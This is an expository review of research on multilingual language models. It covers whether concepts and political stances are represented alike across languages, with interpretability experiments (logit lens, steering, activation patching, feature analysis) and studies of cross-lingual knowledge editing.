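Numbers, words for time and common kinship terms aligned best across languages, with scores from 0.49 to 0.84. "Food" scored 0.42, "dog" 0.37 and "sad" 0.32, while "branch" and "feather" scored 0.12. These scores look low partly because the measure is strict. When the researchers compared two different collections of English text, the average was only 0.53. Words aligned better between languages whose speakers have similar cultures, even after the researchers accounted for geography and the history of the languages.

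Thompson and colleagues found no significant link between how concrete a word is and how well it aligns across languages. In *Local similarity and global variability characterize the semantic space of human languages*, Lewis, Cahill and colleagues (2023) compared 10,000 words in 35 languages, including the relations between words with very different meanings, and found that abstract words vary more than concrete ones. They attribute the different result to their larger sample of words and comparisons. If they are right, political words are probably among the harder ones to translate, since their examples of abstract words include "democracy" and "injustice".

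But a word can have different associations in two languages and still express the same concept. "Food" will appear near different dishes in Thai and Swedish texts, although Thais and Swedes both know what food is. When people rated how similar Dutch and English translations were in meaning, the correlation between their ratings and the alignment scores was only 0.33, so the scores capture just part of what people mean by similar meaning.

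*Censorship of Online Encyclopedias* (Yang and Roberts, 2021) avoids the problem of translation by comparing two sources in Chinese. It examines word embeddings trained on Baidu Baike, an encyclopedia subject to Chinese censorship, and on Chinese-language Wikipedia, which China regularly blocks. The two sets linked words about democracy, freedom, equality and collective action to very different adjectives. When classifiers used the embeddings to judge whether news headlines were positive or negative, those using the Baidu Baike embeddings tended to rate headlines about subjects such as democracy more negatively.

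The result shows that texts in the same language can carry different political associations, so a model's answers in Chinese may depend on which Chinese texts it learned from. But the comparison cannot isolate the effect of censorship, because the encyclopedias differ in other ways, including who writes them.

It also cannot separate concepts from stances. A writer who understands democracy as free elections but believes that elections lead to chaos will put "democracy" near negative adjectives, and so will a writer who uses the word for mob rule, although only the first shares the liberal concept. The embeddings are an older kind that gives a word the same list of numbers in every sentence. Today's chatbots compute hidden states that depend on context, so they can represent the same word differently in a party speech and in a protest leaflet.

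### Political roles in fourteen languages

A model may understand an ideology the same way in every language without favouring it in any of them. This distinction matters for interpreting *Navigating the digital spectrum*, in which Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) gave the Political Compass questionnaire, with its economic and social axes, to eight open models from Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 families in 14 languages. The models answered either with no assigned role or in one of five roles: libertarian left, libertarian right, authoritarian left, authoritarian right and centrist. Some prompts only named the role, and others explained its economic and social principles.

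In this part of the study, the researchers measured the probability that a model gave to each option, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", rather than collecting written answers. They used these probabilities to calculate the model's expected position on each axis, from −10 to 10. They tested each model and role with 300 combinations of language, wording and format. They also reversed the order of the options and balanced the results. Without that step, a model that always chose the first option would have scored 4.36 towards the authoritarian end, regardless of the content of the statements.

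Changing the language often moved a model's position by about 0.5 to 0.8 points, but the roles usually kept the same positions relative to one another. A model playing a libertarian leftist stayed closer to the libertarian left than to the authoritarian right in every language. Debevc and colleagues suggest that the models are probably applying "a broadly shared ideological representation" rather than a separate one for each language.

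The stable arrangement is less surprising given how far apart some roles were. On the economic axis, Gemma 3 12B scored −7.42 as a Marxist and +6.94 as a supporter of laissez-faire. Because these scores are more than 14 points apart, a shift of less than one point could not reverse their order.

The arrangement also does not show that the models use one internal encoding for all languages, since the study looked only at answer probabilities and not at hidden states. Texts in Slovenian and Persian probably both say that Marxists favour public ownership, so a model could learn this separately in each language and still put Marxists in the same place. The longer prompts supplied some of the answers by describing what each ideology stands for, and the larger models generally moved further from the centre when given these prompts.

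Even if the models use a single political map, that does not show that they hold a position on it. A political scientist in Delhi could fill in the questionnaire first as a Marxist and then as a free-market libertarian, and produce the same arrangement in Hindi and English. Nobody could infer the political scientist's own views from the result.

The study's figures for the largest Gemma model show how much playing a role can differ from having a default leaning. Each figure is the share of statements, pooled across languages, on which the model's most likely answer pointed in the expected direction, with chance at 50%. With no role or the centrist role, the expected direction is the libertarian left, where earlier studies had placed most models.

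| Role given to Gemma 3 27B | Economic statements | Social statements |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71% | 70% |
| Centrist | 64% | 71% |
| Libertarian left | 84% | 94% |
| Libertarian right | 85% | 70% |
| Authoritarian left | 89% | 53% |
| Authoritarian right | 77% | 81% |

The model's answers were more consistently authoritarian right when it was asked to take that position than they were libertarian left by default. How well it can answer from an ideology's position is therefore a poor guide to its default leaning.

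The answers without a role are better evidence of expressed values. With no role, Gemma 3 12B averaged −2.73 on the economic scale. Its distance from zero is more than three times the typical shift between languages, so the model probably leaned left in most or all of them. This is some evidence of a consistent stance, at least on this questionnaire, and it does not depend on how the roles are arranged. Debevc and colleagues still say that their method does not reveal a hidden internal ideology.

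The centrist role reduced the share of economic statements on which Gemma 3 27B chose a "strongly" option from 61% to 21%, but most of its answers still leaned left. Its default leaning may have persisted despite the instruction to be a centrist. Alternatively, the model may have answered as a centrist, but with a political centre further left than the questionnaire's.

A similar ambiguity affects the authoritarian left, the hardest role for the models to play. Excluding the smallest model, which answered at chance level throughout, 74% of economic answers moved left as requested, but only 48% of social answers moved in the authoritarian direction. In a separate English test, one written answer from Gemma 3 27B in this role opposed retribution and argued for reforming offenders and addressing the conditions that lead to crime. The model may associate these views with authoritarian socialists,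 in which case its concept of the ideology differs from the questionnaire's. But many authoritarian socialist states punished crime harshly, so another possibility is that the model's default values influenced its answer. The study cannot distinguish these explanations, although it found that outright refusals were too rare to explain the pattern.

A label whose meaning differs between languages would make a better test. In American English, a "liberal" usually wants more government spending and regulation, while in French *libéral* usually describes someone who favours free markets. A model that interprets both words correctly should give more economically right-wing answers when assigned the role of a *libéral* than that of a "liberal". Its answers would differ because the words mean different things, and its own politics need not have changed. A model that gave the same answers in both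 roles would look more consistent, but it would probably be applying the American meaning to the French word.

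## Do models represent a concept the same way in every language?

Researchers have to examine a model's hidden states to find out whether it has one encoding of fairness or a separate one for each language. They decode these states into words, add directions to them, copy them between prompts and break them down into simpler parts. Most of this work is about simple words, grammar and facts, such as "flower", the plural or the capital of France. How models encode contested concepts such as fairness is much less clear.

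### The logit lens

A model normally turns only its last hidden state into words. It multiplies the hidden state h by a matrix U, which gives a score z for every token in the vocabulary, and then converts the scores into probabilities:

z = Uh, P(next token is t) = e^(z_t) / Σ_k e^(z_k)

Hidden states have the same length at every layer, so a researcher can apply this step to an earlier layer and see which word the model would have produced if it had stopped there. The blogger nostalgebraist introduced this technique, known as the logit lens, in 2020.

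Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, applied it to Llama 2, a family of open models from Meta whose training text was about 90% English and only 0.13% Chinese. In one task, the model saw four French words with their Chinese translations and had to translate a fifth, such as *fleur* (flower). The researchers chose 139 Chinese words that were single tokens and had single-token English equivalents, so they could read off the probability of both at every layer. In the largest model, which has 80 layers, the result changed in three phases:

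| Layers | What the logit lens shows |
|---|---|
| 1–40 | Almost every token in the vocabulary is about equally likely |
| 41–70 | The English word is more likely than the Chinese one |
| 71–80 | The Chinese word takes over |

Wendler and colleagues suggest that the middle layers work with concepts rather than English words, but that these concepts lie closer to English words than to others because the model was trained on so much English. They were cautious about concluding that the model translates French into English and then English into Chinese, because only a small part of the hidden state in the middle layers affects the choice of the next word. On a scale where the vectors for output words average 100%, the hidden states scored about 20% until layer 70 and then rose to 30%. The rest of the hidden state may carry information that the logit lens cannot decode.

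Part of the detour through English may also come from how the model splits words into tokens. When the model only had to repeat a Chinese word, that word became likely at about the same time as its English translation, or sooner. With French, German and Russian words, the English translation still became likely first. All the Chinese words in the test were single tokens, compared with 55% of the French words and 13% of the Russian ones.

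### Steering with vectors from another language

The logit lens only observes the model. Steering changes it, by adding a vector v to the hidden state at a layer:

h ← h + γv, for example with v = h(love) − h(hate)

The number γ sets the strength. Adding this v should make the model more likely to write about love.

In *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) built such vectors for 72 target words, such as "animal", from sentences in English, French, German, Dutch and Mandarin. They then gave four open models the beginning of a sentence that could continue in many ways, such as "They adopted a". They counted steering as successful if the sentence contained the target word and remained coherent.

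Vectors built from English sentences worked best, even when both the prompt and the answer were in another language. For example, an English vector was generally more effective than a French one at making a model write about animals in French. Schut and colleagues argue that vectors from every language should work about equally well if the encoding were language-neutral, and conclude that models make their key decisions in a space closest to English.

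Another explanation is that the models understand English best, so English sentences give a more precise estimate of a direction that all the languages share. The vectors for the same topic did point in fairly similar directions across languages, although each also had a language-specific component.

The researchers also used the logit lens on whole sentences and counted how often the English equivalent of a word appeared inside the model before the word itself. For Mandarin, the figure was 71% in Gemma 2 27B, which Google built for English, and 41% in Aya 23 35B, which covers 23 languages. Mixtral 8x22B and Llama 3.1 70B were in between, at 69% and 55%. English equivalents appeared much more often for nouns and verbs than for words such as "the" and "of". When Llama wrote a French sentence about a boat, English words for water, lake and sun appeared in its middle layers, but no English equivalents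 of *du* and *le* did.

Schut and colleagues also blended the hidden states for "the capital of Canada is" in English and in another language, such as Dutch. The models still answered correctly about as often as in the two languages separately, and the blending mainly affected the answer's language. This suggests that the fact and the language are at least partly separable, which is hard to explain if each language has its own store of facts.

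### Copying a concept from one prompt to another

Activation patching tests this separation more directly. A researcher runs the model on two prompts, copies a hidden state from the first run into the second, and sees how the output changes.

Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, used two translation prompts with Llama 2 7B. One asked for "book" to be translated from German into Italian, and the other for "lemon" from French into Chinese. They copied the hidden state of the last token from the book prompt into the lemon prompt, one layer at a time:

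| Layer of the copied hidden state | Most likely output |
|---|---|
| 0–11 | "Lemon" in Chinese |
| 12–16 | "Lemon" in Italian |
| 17–31 | "Book" in Italian |

Copying at the early layers had no effect. From layer 12, copying transferred the output language, but it did not transfer the concept until about layer 17. The researchers could also change the concept without changing the language. When they copied the hidden states of the word "book" itself onto the word "lemon", the model produced "book" in Chinese.

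These results do not rule out separate encodings of "book" for German and French, with the model translating from each of them. To test for this, Dumas and colleagues averaged the hidden states for one concept over several languages. If each hidden state is the sum of a part for the concept, z_C, and a part for the language, z_ℓ, then the average over k languages is

(1/k) Σ (z_C + z_ℓ) = z_C + (1/k) Σ z_ℓ

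If a model represents a concept separately from language, averaging its representations of that concept across languages should preserve the concept and blend only the language-specific parts. Otherwise, the model should be unable to use the average.

The researchers averaged the hidden states for the same concept from prompts in German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian, and put the result into the prompt that asked for a translation from French into Chinese. The model gave the right Chinese word a higher probability than when the hidden state came from a single language. Averaging over different examples with the same pair of languages did not produce this gain, so the improvement came from combining languages. The averaging result also held in several other models, including Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen. Llama 2 could also define a concept from the concept's averaged hidden state about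 as well as when asked normally.

This is strong evidence of a shared representation, at least for simple concepts that have a word in every language. Dumas and colleagues did not test more complex concepts, or ones tied to a particular language, such as the German *Waldeinsamkeit*, the feeling of being alone in the woods and connected to nature.

### Breaking hidden states into features

A single number in a hidden state rarely stands for one thing. In one small model, the same number responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. A sparse autoencoder tries to untangle such mixtures. It is a separate network that learns to write each hidden state x as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

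x = b + Σ f_i v_i + ε

Each direction v_i is called a feature, and f_i measures how active it is. Most f_i are zero for any given text. The constant b is the same for every text, and ε is whatever the features leave unexplained. Researchers interpret a feature by looking at the texts that activate it. If a feature is active on plural nouns in English, Turkish and Arabic, for example, it probably encodes the plural in all three.

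Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, looked for such features in Llama 3 8B and Aya 23 8B. They trained linear probes to detect grammatical concepts such as gender, number and tense in 23 languages, then found the 32 features that most influenced each probe. For some concepts, up to half of these features were the same across languages. One feature was among the most influential in all 15 of the languages with grammatical gender.

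The probes relied heavily on these shared features. Removing every feature that was influential in at least two languages cut the probes' average accuracy for Llama 3 to 61%, which the researchers describe as near chance. Removing only the most widely shared quarter of them cut it to 64%. The researchers could also alter the grammar of the models' translations, for instance from singular to plural, by changing shared features while the models were translating. So at least some of these features affect what the models write as well as what a probe can detect.

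The autoencoders learned their features from mostly English text. They could also reconstruct hidden states in other languages, but they may have missed features that exist only in one language, such as Korean, which would make the overlap between languages look larger than it is.

### Tracing a whole computation

A sparse autoencoder describes the hidden states at one layer. A cross-layer transcoder learns features that reproduce what each layer adds to the hidden state, and a feature can contribute to any later layer. Researchers can use these features to graph which ones activate which others and how they lead to the output.

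In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), published on its Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the sentence "The opposite of 'small' is" in English, French and Chinese. The graphs contained groups of features for the idea of an opposite, for smallness and for the language of the answer. Anthropic replaced one group at a time:

| Features replaced | Result in each language |
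|---|---|
| Opposite → synonym | A word that means the same as "small" |
| Small → hot | An opposite of "hot" |
| One language → another | The right answer, in the new language |

The replacement features for "synonym" and "hot" came from English prompts but also worked in French and Chinese. The synonym features had to be about four times as active as normal before the answer changed, so the graph probably leaves out part of the mechanism. The details of the circuits also differed between languages. Of the 27 features in the groups Anthropic identified as multilingual, 20 were active in all three languages, but only 10 were influential enough to appear in all three graphs.

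Anthropic also measured feature overlap between paragraphs on many subjects and their translations. For each layer, the researchers divided the number of features active on both versions by the number active on either. If a French paragraph and its Chinese translation each activate 100 features and share 60, the overlap is 60/140, or 43%. Overlap was highest in the middle layers. It was higher in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model, especially between languages with different scripts. In its plain-language summary, Anthropic calls the result "a degree of conceptual universality".

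### Models trained without English

If the shared space depends on English, a model that never learned English should not have one. In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026) tested this by training small models on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese, with English making up 20% to 90% of the training data. They trained another model on equal amounts of the other four languages and no English.

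They scored each feature by how evenly its activity was spread over the languages:

H = −Σ p_ℓ log p_ℓ / log 5

Here p_ℓ is the share of the feature's activity that occurs in language ℓ. A feature active only in Arabic scores 0, one equally active in French and German but in no other language scores 0.43, and one equally active in all five languages scores 1.

In the 12-layer models, the average score was low in the first layers, rose in the middle and fell again towards the end. The model without English showed the same pattern, with a peak in layers 5 and 6. A shared space therefore does not require English, though English can still influence it. As the share of English in the training text rose, the overlap between English features and those of other languages increased from 77% to 84%.

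These models had at most 178 million parameters, far fewer than current chatbots, although Llama 3.2 1B showed a similar pattern. The score also measures only where a feature is active, so a feature that responds to quotation marks could score close to 1 without encoding any concept.

### Is the shared space English?

Researchers agree that the middle layers hold something in common across languages, but disagree about how English it is. Schut and colleagues say that models reason in a space centred on English. Wendler and colleagues favour shared concepts with a bias towards English. Anthropic describes the features of Claude 3.5 Haiku as genuinely multilingual, with English as the default output. Most of the evidence is compatible with more than one of these views:

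| Finding | If the shared space is centred on English | If it is neutral between languages |
|---|---|---|
| The logit lens shows English words | Expected | Possible, if shared features are connected more strongly to English output |
| English steering vectors work best | Expected | Possible, if English text gives more precise vectors |
| A concept's average over languages still works | Expected, if every language's version lies near the same English-like point | Expected |
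| A model trained without English has multilingual middle layers | Possible, since a model trained mostly on English could still centre on it | Expected |

Anthropic's graphs suggest why the logit lens might show English even if the concepts are language-neutral. The multilingual features for "large" often had a stronger direct effect on the English word than on its French or Chinese equivalents. Other languages depended more on features that combine the concept with a particular language. The logit lens skips the later layers, so it could miss much of what these features contribute and show the English word by default. This account fits the three phases in Llama 2 well, but it does not explain why English vectors are better for steering.

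Some languages also seem to be further from the shared space than others. In *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis*, Tezuka and Inoue (2025) compared hidden states in Llama 3 8B for sentences with the same meaning in English, Dutch, Italian, Japanese and Korean. Dutch and Italian stayed close to English throughout the model. Japanese and Korean moved towards English in the middle layers but never fully converged with it.

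Tezuka and Inoue also identified neurons that move text from a particular language into the shared space. Switching off 1,000 of them, about 0.2% of the total, sharply reduced the model's ability to place translations closer together than unrelated sentences. Switching off 1,000 random neurons from the same layers had almost no effect. However, the researchers assumed that the shared space was centred on English and used English sentences to locate it, so their results cannot show whether it is centred on English.

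A useful next step would be to apply the logit lens to models trained mostly on a language other than English. If a model trained mainly on Chinese showed Chinese words in its middle layers while translating from French into German, the likely cause would be that Chinese dominates its training text. Whether a model's space is centred on English matters because such a space could carry associations from English texts into other languages. On either view, though, the model uses one encoding for several languages.

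### When a recurring feature does nothing

Many of these findings rest on features that are active in several languages. Two studies from autumn 2026, by largely the same team, show that relying on such features can lead researchers to overestimate or underestimate how much of a model's representation is shared across languages.

In *Recurrence Is Not Enough*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) looked for features in Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 3 4B that make the model start translating. They searched in four settings: English to Chinese with instructions in English, Chinese to English with instructions in Chinese, and Chinese to Japanese with instructions in either language. In each model, 22 features were selected in all four settings. They then tested each feature by doubling its activity and by setting it to zero. If the feature matters, doubling should improve translations and setting it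 to zero should make them worse.

Only one feature in each model behaved this way consistently. Doubling the one in Gemma 2 raised a standard score of translation quality by 2.3 to 5.2 points in the four settings, and switching it off lowered the score by 0.5 to 5.9 points. Across a wider set of 23 language combinations, some without English, doubling the feature improved Gemma 2's translations every time, and doubling the corresponding feature in Gemma 3 helped in all but one. The other 21 features in each model had effects that were small, inconsistent or in the wrong direction.

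If most recurring features have so little effect, a large overlap in active features is weak evidence that a model processes two languages in the same way. This applies to the overlap Anthropic found between translated paragraphs and to the scores of Harrasse and colleagues, but less to the replacement experiments in Claude, because those changed the answers.

Counting features can also miss representations that languages share. Brinkmann and colleagues had found only weak overlap between languages in the features for negation. In *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation*, Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues (2026) instead tested negation by changing a model's hidden states. They took 150 pairs of sentences that differed only in a negation, such as "We will finish the chapter tonight" and "We will not finish the chapter tonight". They calculated a direction for negation separately in English, French,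 Vietnamese and Chinese by averaging the difference between the hidden states of the negative and positive sentences. They then added this direction to the hidden states of other sentences, or subtracted it from them, while a model was translating those sentences.

A direction from one language could also add or remove negations in translations from the others. In the three models where transfer was strongest, the English direction added a negation to 93–100% of translations from the other three languages and removed one from 88–99%. Across all six models and four languages, the ranges were 48–100% for adding a negation and 77–99% for removing one. Random directions almost never had this effect. A translation counted as a success only if it stayed in the right language, remained coherent and otherwise kept its content.

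The direction seems to encode more than the word "not". In 44 cases where a model had translated a Chinese negative with a word such as "unwilling", subtracting the direction still reversed the meaning 68% of the time, for example from "unwilling" to "want". In each of the three models with a suitable sparse autoencoder, a single feature was enough to control negation in every language. English was the source or target language in all the main tests, but the researchers report that changing the target language made little difference.

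### Similar languages share more

The evidence on grammar points to something between one encoding for all languages and a separate encoding for each. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues, 2026) covers three grammatical constructions in up to 15 languages and four models. One construction was subject-verb agreement, as in "The man near the cabinet is" and "The men near the cabinet are".

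The researchers used a method called distributed alignment search. It looks for a single direction a in the hidden states that controls the choice between "is" and "are". Suppose b is the hidden state for the sentence about one man and s the hidden state for the sentence about several. The method replaces only the part of b that lies along a:

b′ = b + (s·a − b·a)a

The replacement changes only the component along the direction a. Training adjusts a until the replacement makes the model choose "are" after "The man near the cabinet". The researchers then applied a direction learned in English to sentences in Italian or Bulgarian. If it also changed the verb in one of those languages, the model probably uses a common mechanism for that language and English.

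Directions transferred between languages in all four models and all three constructions. The effect was much weaker when a direction was applied to a different construction, or when the sentences were paired with arbitrary, ungrammatical endings. But transfer was stronger between languages with similar syntax. Larger models did not share less between languages overall, though for the two agreement constructions there was some evidence that their sharing depended slightly more on how similar the languages were.

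The strength of the evidence depends on the method. Boguraev and colleagues point out that a powerful enough probe can learn a property itself instead of finding it in the model. They also note that sparse autoencoders can find seemingly meaningful features even in untrained models, and that retraining an autoencoder can produce different features. A direction found in one language is stronger evidence of a shared representation if it changes the model's output in another.

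If concepts follow the same pattern as grammar, a model shares its representations more between some languages than others. Experiments with closely related European languages may then exaggerate how much a model shares between English and Korean.

### Models that know only one language

A model might represent a concept the same way in several languages because it learned them together. To test whether representations can be shared without joint training, Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, compared models that had each learned a single language, with separate vocabularies, parameters and training texts. Most of the tests used small models with 125 million parameters in nine languages, which gives 36 pairs. English made up at most 0.1% of the training text for the other languages, too little to explain the results.

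The hidden states of two such models are not directly comparable, because the same position in the list can mean something different in each. But the relations between sentences can still be similar. Two maps of Europe can have different scales and orientations and still put Paris closer to Brussels than to Athens. Zhou and colleagues measured this similarity with centred kernel alignment, or CKA:

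CKA(X, Y) = HSIC(X, Y) / √(HSIC(X, X) × HSIC(Y, Y))

X contains one model's hidden states for a set of sentences, and Y the other model's hidden states for their translations. For each model, the calculation in effect builds a table of how similar every sentence is to every other. HSIC measures how closely the two tables match, and the denominator puts the result on a scale from 0 to 1. Rotating or uniformly scaling the hidden states does not change the score.

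On one standard set of translated sentences, the average CKA at the last layer was 0.78. It fell to 0.17 when the researchers shuffled the sentences in one language so that they no longer lined up with their translations. The gap must come from the meaning or structure that a sentence shares with its translation, because the models and the sentences were the same in both cases. Similar languages matched better, with English and German scoring 0.82 and Chinese and Arabic 0.64. Five larger models from different research groups, each with roughly a billion parameters, averaged 0.71 for matched sentences and 0.18 for shuffled ones.

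These scores depend on how the researchers summarised each sentence. The figure of 0.78 comes from a method that gives more weight to later words. When they compared individual words with their translations instead, the average was only 0.38, although the figure for shuffled sentences was also lower, at 0.03.

A high CKA shows that two spaces could be aligned, but not how. Zhou and colleagues therefore looked for a rotation W that would turn one model's hidden states into the other's:

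minimise ‖XW − Y‖², subject to WᵀW = I

W can rotate and reflect the space but not stretch it. The researchers fitted it on about 4,000 sentence pairs and tested it on about 1,000 others. With W applied, the closest hidden state in the other model belonged to the correct translation 88.7% of the time, compared with 0.2% without it. Mappings that could also stretch the space reached about 81%.

### Moving a fact from an English model into a German one

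In the last experiment, Zhou and colleagues tested whether one model could use another's hidden states. They ran the English model on a sentence such as "The capital of France is" and the German model on the same sentence about a different country. They took the English model's hidden states for "France", rotated them, and put them in place of the German model's hidden states for the other country. They then checked whether this made the German model more likely to answer "Paris". They had fitted the rotation earlier on whole sentences and did not train it further on capitals.

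| What replaced the German model's hidden states | How often the new country's capital became more likely |
|---|---|
| The German model's own hidden states for the new country | 98% |
| The English model's hidden states, rotated | 85% |
| Random numbers with a similar distribution | About 50% |

The rotated English hidden states succeeded in 66% to 85% of cases across German, French, Spanish, Japanese and Chinese. Without the rotation, they did worse than chance. The method also did better than random numbers on six other kinds of facts between English and German, although some of those samples were too small for a clear result.

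Zhou and colleagues describe this as flipping the German model's prediction, but they count any rise in the probability of the new answer as a success. An increase from 1% to 2% qualifies even if the model would still output the original capital. For each language, they also chose which layers to replace so that the method would work as well as possible. The experiment shows that some factual content carries over, but not how often the German model would output "Paris".

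The English and German models do not share a representation in the sense that languages within one multilingual model can, because each model has its own coordinates. Researchers connected them with a rotation fitted on thousands of translated sentences. Dumas and colleagues needed no rotation to copy "book" between languages within Llama 2. Learning languages together therefore seems to add common coordinates to a similarity that would partly arise anyway.

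### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Models with no training languages in common can arrange sentences in similar ways, perhaps because their training texts describe the same world. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that models converge on a common representation of the world as they become more capable, even if they differ in design and training data or work with images instead of text. The results of Zhou and colleagues fit this idea, since CKA between languages rose with the amount of training text, and models that predicted text better were also more closely aligned.

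*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) argues that much of the earlier evidence for the hypothesis was an artefact of model size. Models with longer hidden states can score higher on similarity measures such as CKA even when they have nothing in common, and models with more layers offer more chances of finding a pair of layers that happen to match. After correcting for both effects, the paper found that the convergence in overall geometry largely disappeared, but the same items were still close neighbours in different models. It proposes the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, a weaker claim that models converge on which items are close neighbours.

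*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that models increasingly agree about which items are neighbours, but not about the distances between them. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) rank the possible kinds of agreement from weak to strong. They argue that the original Platonic Representation Hypothesis is a claim about the strongest kind, but that its evidence comes from the overlap between neighbours, which is close to the weakest.

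This criticism applies less to Zhou and colleagues' work than to earlier studies. They compared matched and shuffled sentences in the same models, so the length of the hidden states cannot explain the gap between 0.78 and 0.17. They also reported scores from the last layer rather than the best-matching one. Size alone may explain some of the higher scores in their larger models, but CKA also rose with more training text when model size stayed the same. A remaining weakness is that a few dominant directions in the hidden states can determine most of a CKA score.

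### Similar geometry without a common outlook

If a model's hidden states for English and Arabic sentences have a similar geometry, that is only weak evidence that the model has the same outlook in both languages. The experiments with separate models suggest that much of this similarity would appear even if the model's outlook differed between them, because both languages have words for rain, money and marriage, and people use them to describe similar situations.

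Zhou and colleagues did not test what their models would say about politics or morality. The models might agree on some of these questions, but showing that would require separate evidence. A direct test of whether models with similar representations also share values would be to train one model on texts by socialists and another on texts by supporters of free markets, both in the same language. Both models would have to learn that strikes involve workers, wages and employers and can stop production. A rotation would probably align most of their hidden states, even if one model defended strikes and the other condemned them.

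Two models could also represent a few hundred politically important words differently without much effect on a CKA score calculated from sentences on all kinds of subjects. Words like "democracy" and "freedom", for example, have different associations in Baidu Baike and Chinese-language Wikipedia.

Activation patching and steering give better evidence than geometry does that one model uses the same encoding in several languages. But a model can use a shared encoding to argue for or against the same claim. For example, the English direction for negation could turn a statement into its denial, or a denial into a statement, in all four languages.

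## Does a shared representation make answers consistent?

If a model stored each fact once and used that store in every language, its answers should agree across languages. Factual questions are a good test of this because researchers can check the answers. Experiments show that a model can give the same right answer in two languages without a common store. They also show that a model can compute the right answer in a form common to both languages but still answer incorrectly in one of them.

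### The same answer from separate stores

Ifergan and colleagues measured how often a model's answers agree across languages and compared this with how often an edit made in one language also takes effect in another. They collected about 35,000 facts from Wikidata, such as the city where Bach was born, and turned them into fill-in-the-blank sentences in 13 languages. Each type of fact had three wordings per language. The four main models, each with 7 billion parameters, were BLOOM, which is multilingual; Qwen, built for Chinese and English; and Llama 2 and Mistral, built mainly for English.

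Their measure of consistency is the same ratio as positive transfer:

C(l₁, l₂) = (facts the model gets right in both l₁ and l₂) / (facts it gets right in l₁)

To measure sharing, they edited 500 known facts in each language and counted how many of the false answers also appeared in the others:

SR(l₁, l₂) = (edits made in l₁ that work in both l₁ and l₂) / (edits made in l₁ that work in l₁)

Averaged over pairs of languages with different scripts, BLOOM's consistency was 36%, but its sharing was only 8.4%. These were the highest averages of any model for such pairs. The results for facts and edits in English show how far the two measures can diverge:

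| Language of the question | English facts BLOOM also got right | English edits that carried over |
|---|---|---|
| English, across wordings | 81% | 82% |
| French | 53% | 42% |
| Italian | 35% | 24% |
| Spanish | 17% | 28% |
| Bengali | 45% | 2% |
| Chinese | 28% | 5% |
| Arabic | 23% | 2% |

Of the facts BLOOM got right in English, it got almost as many right in Bengali as in French, but editing a fact in English hardly ever changed its answer in Bengali. The simplest explanation is that the English and Bengali training texts mention the same well-known facts, and the model learned them separately in each language.

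The sharing figures are probably too low, though. An edit rewrites only a few layers, and the model may be able to retrieve the same fact in other ways, as Ifergan and colleagues acknowledge. The model also has to spell the false answer in Bengali exactly as the researchers did. Still, three editing methods gave similar results, with a correlation of 0.87.

A model that stores facts separately for each language can't use all of its knowledge in any one language. On average, the four models got 42.5% of the facts right in at least one language, but only 27.6% in their best language and 11.8% in a typical one. If a model could use in every language what it had learned in any of them, it would get about 54% more facts right than it now does in its best language. The paper's abstract puts the possible gain at up to 150%, which these figures do not support. Even 54% may be too high, because a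 model gets 39 chances to guess each fact correctly, with three wordings in each of 13 languages.

### Why the script matters

Edits spread most easily between languages with the same script, at an average rate of 37.6% in Mistral. They spread more among Russian, Ukrainian and Bulgarian than between those languages and ones written in the Latin alphabet, even though the models' answers were more consistent between the Cyrillic and Latin groups than within the Cyrillic group.

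This fits Qi and colleagues' suspicion that knowledge spreads through shared pieces of words. "Mozart" is spelled the same in English, French, Italian and Spanish, but in Russian the name is "Моцарт", so an edit tied to the Latin-alphabet tokens would not reach it. In Llama 2 and Mistral, unusually many edits worked in exactly four languages, mostly the four that use the Latin alphabet.

Consistency does not require a common script, however. In *Are Knowledge and Reference in Multilingual Language Models Cross-Lingually Consistent?*, Ai, Ihsani and Kan (2025) took English sentences such as "Paris is the capital of", replaced only the name with its Arabic or Tamil equivalent, and compared the model's predictions for the original and mixed sentences. Of two similar models, the one with a vocabulary of about 900,000 tokens was slightly more consistent than the one with about 250,000, even though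 a larger vocabulary splits words into fewer pieces and so leaves languages with fewer pieces in common. Its representations of the original and mixed sentences matched less closely than the other model's in the early layers but more closely in the later ones, which suggests that it relied more on meaning than on spelling.

### Do edits spread further in newer models?

Ifergan and colleagues tested models from 2022 and 2023. Later editing studies have used newer models of similar size, and edits made in one language still often fail to transfer to others.

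Hu, Zhou and Xiao (2026), in *CLM-Bench*, wrote 1,010 facts about subjects such as Chinese history and literature, first in Chinese and then in English. They edited them in four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. In Llama 3 8B, two editing methods, MEMIT and PMET, gave these scores for producing the new answer:

| Method and language of the edit | Chinese questions | English questions |
|---|---|---|
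| MEMIT, in Chinese | 63% | 20% |
| MEMIT, in English | 44% | 75% |
| PMET, in Chinese | 42% | 20% |
| PMET, in English | 43% | 20% |

PMET scored the same whichever language the edits were in, so it probably had almost no effect on this model. A model without a successful edit therefore seems to score about 43% in Chinese and 20% in English, perhaps because it gets credit for each matching token. Compared with those scores, MEMIT's Chinese edits had no effect in English, and its English edits had almost none in Chinese. The researchers could even edit the model to give one false answer about a fact in Chinese and a different false answer in English.

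Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing*, edited facts in English in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 4B. With the method that worked best on one set of facts, Llama ranked the new answer above the old one in 97% of cases in English and 90% in German, but only 59% in Hindi, 58% in Chinese and 54% in Urdu. The last three figures may reflect very little transfer, because a model that had never learned the fact in Hindi would rank the new answer higher about half the time anyway.

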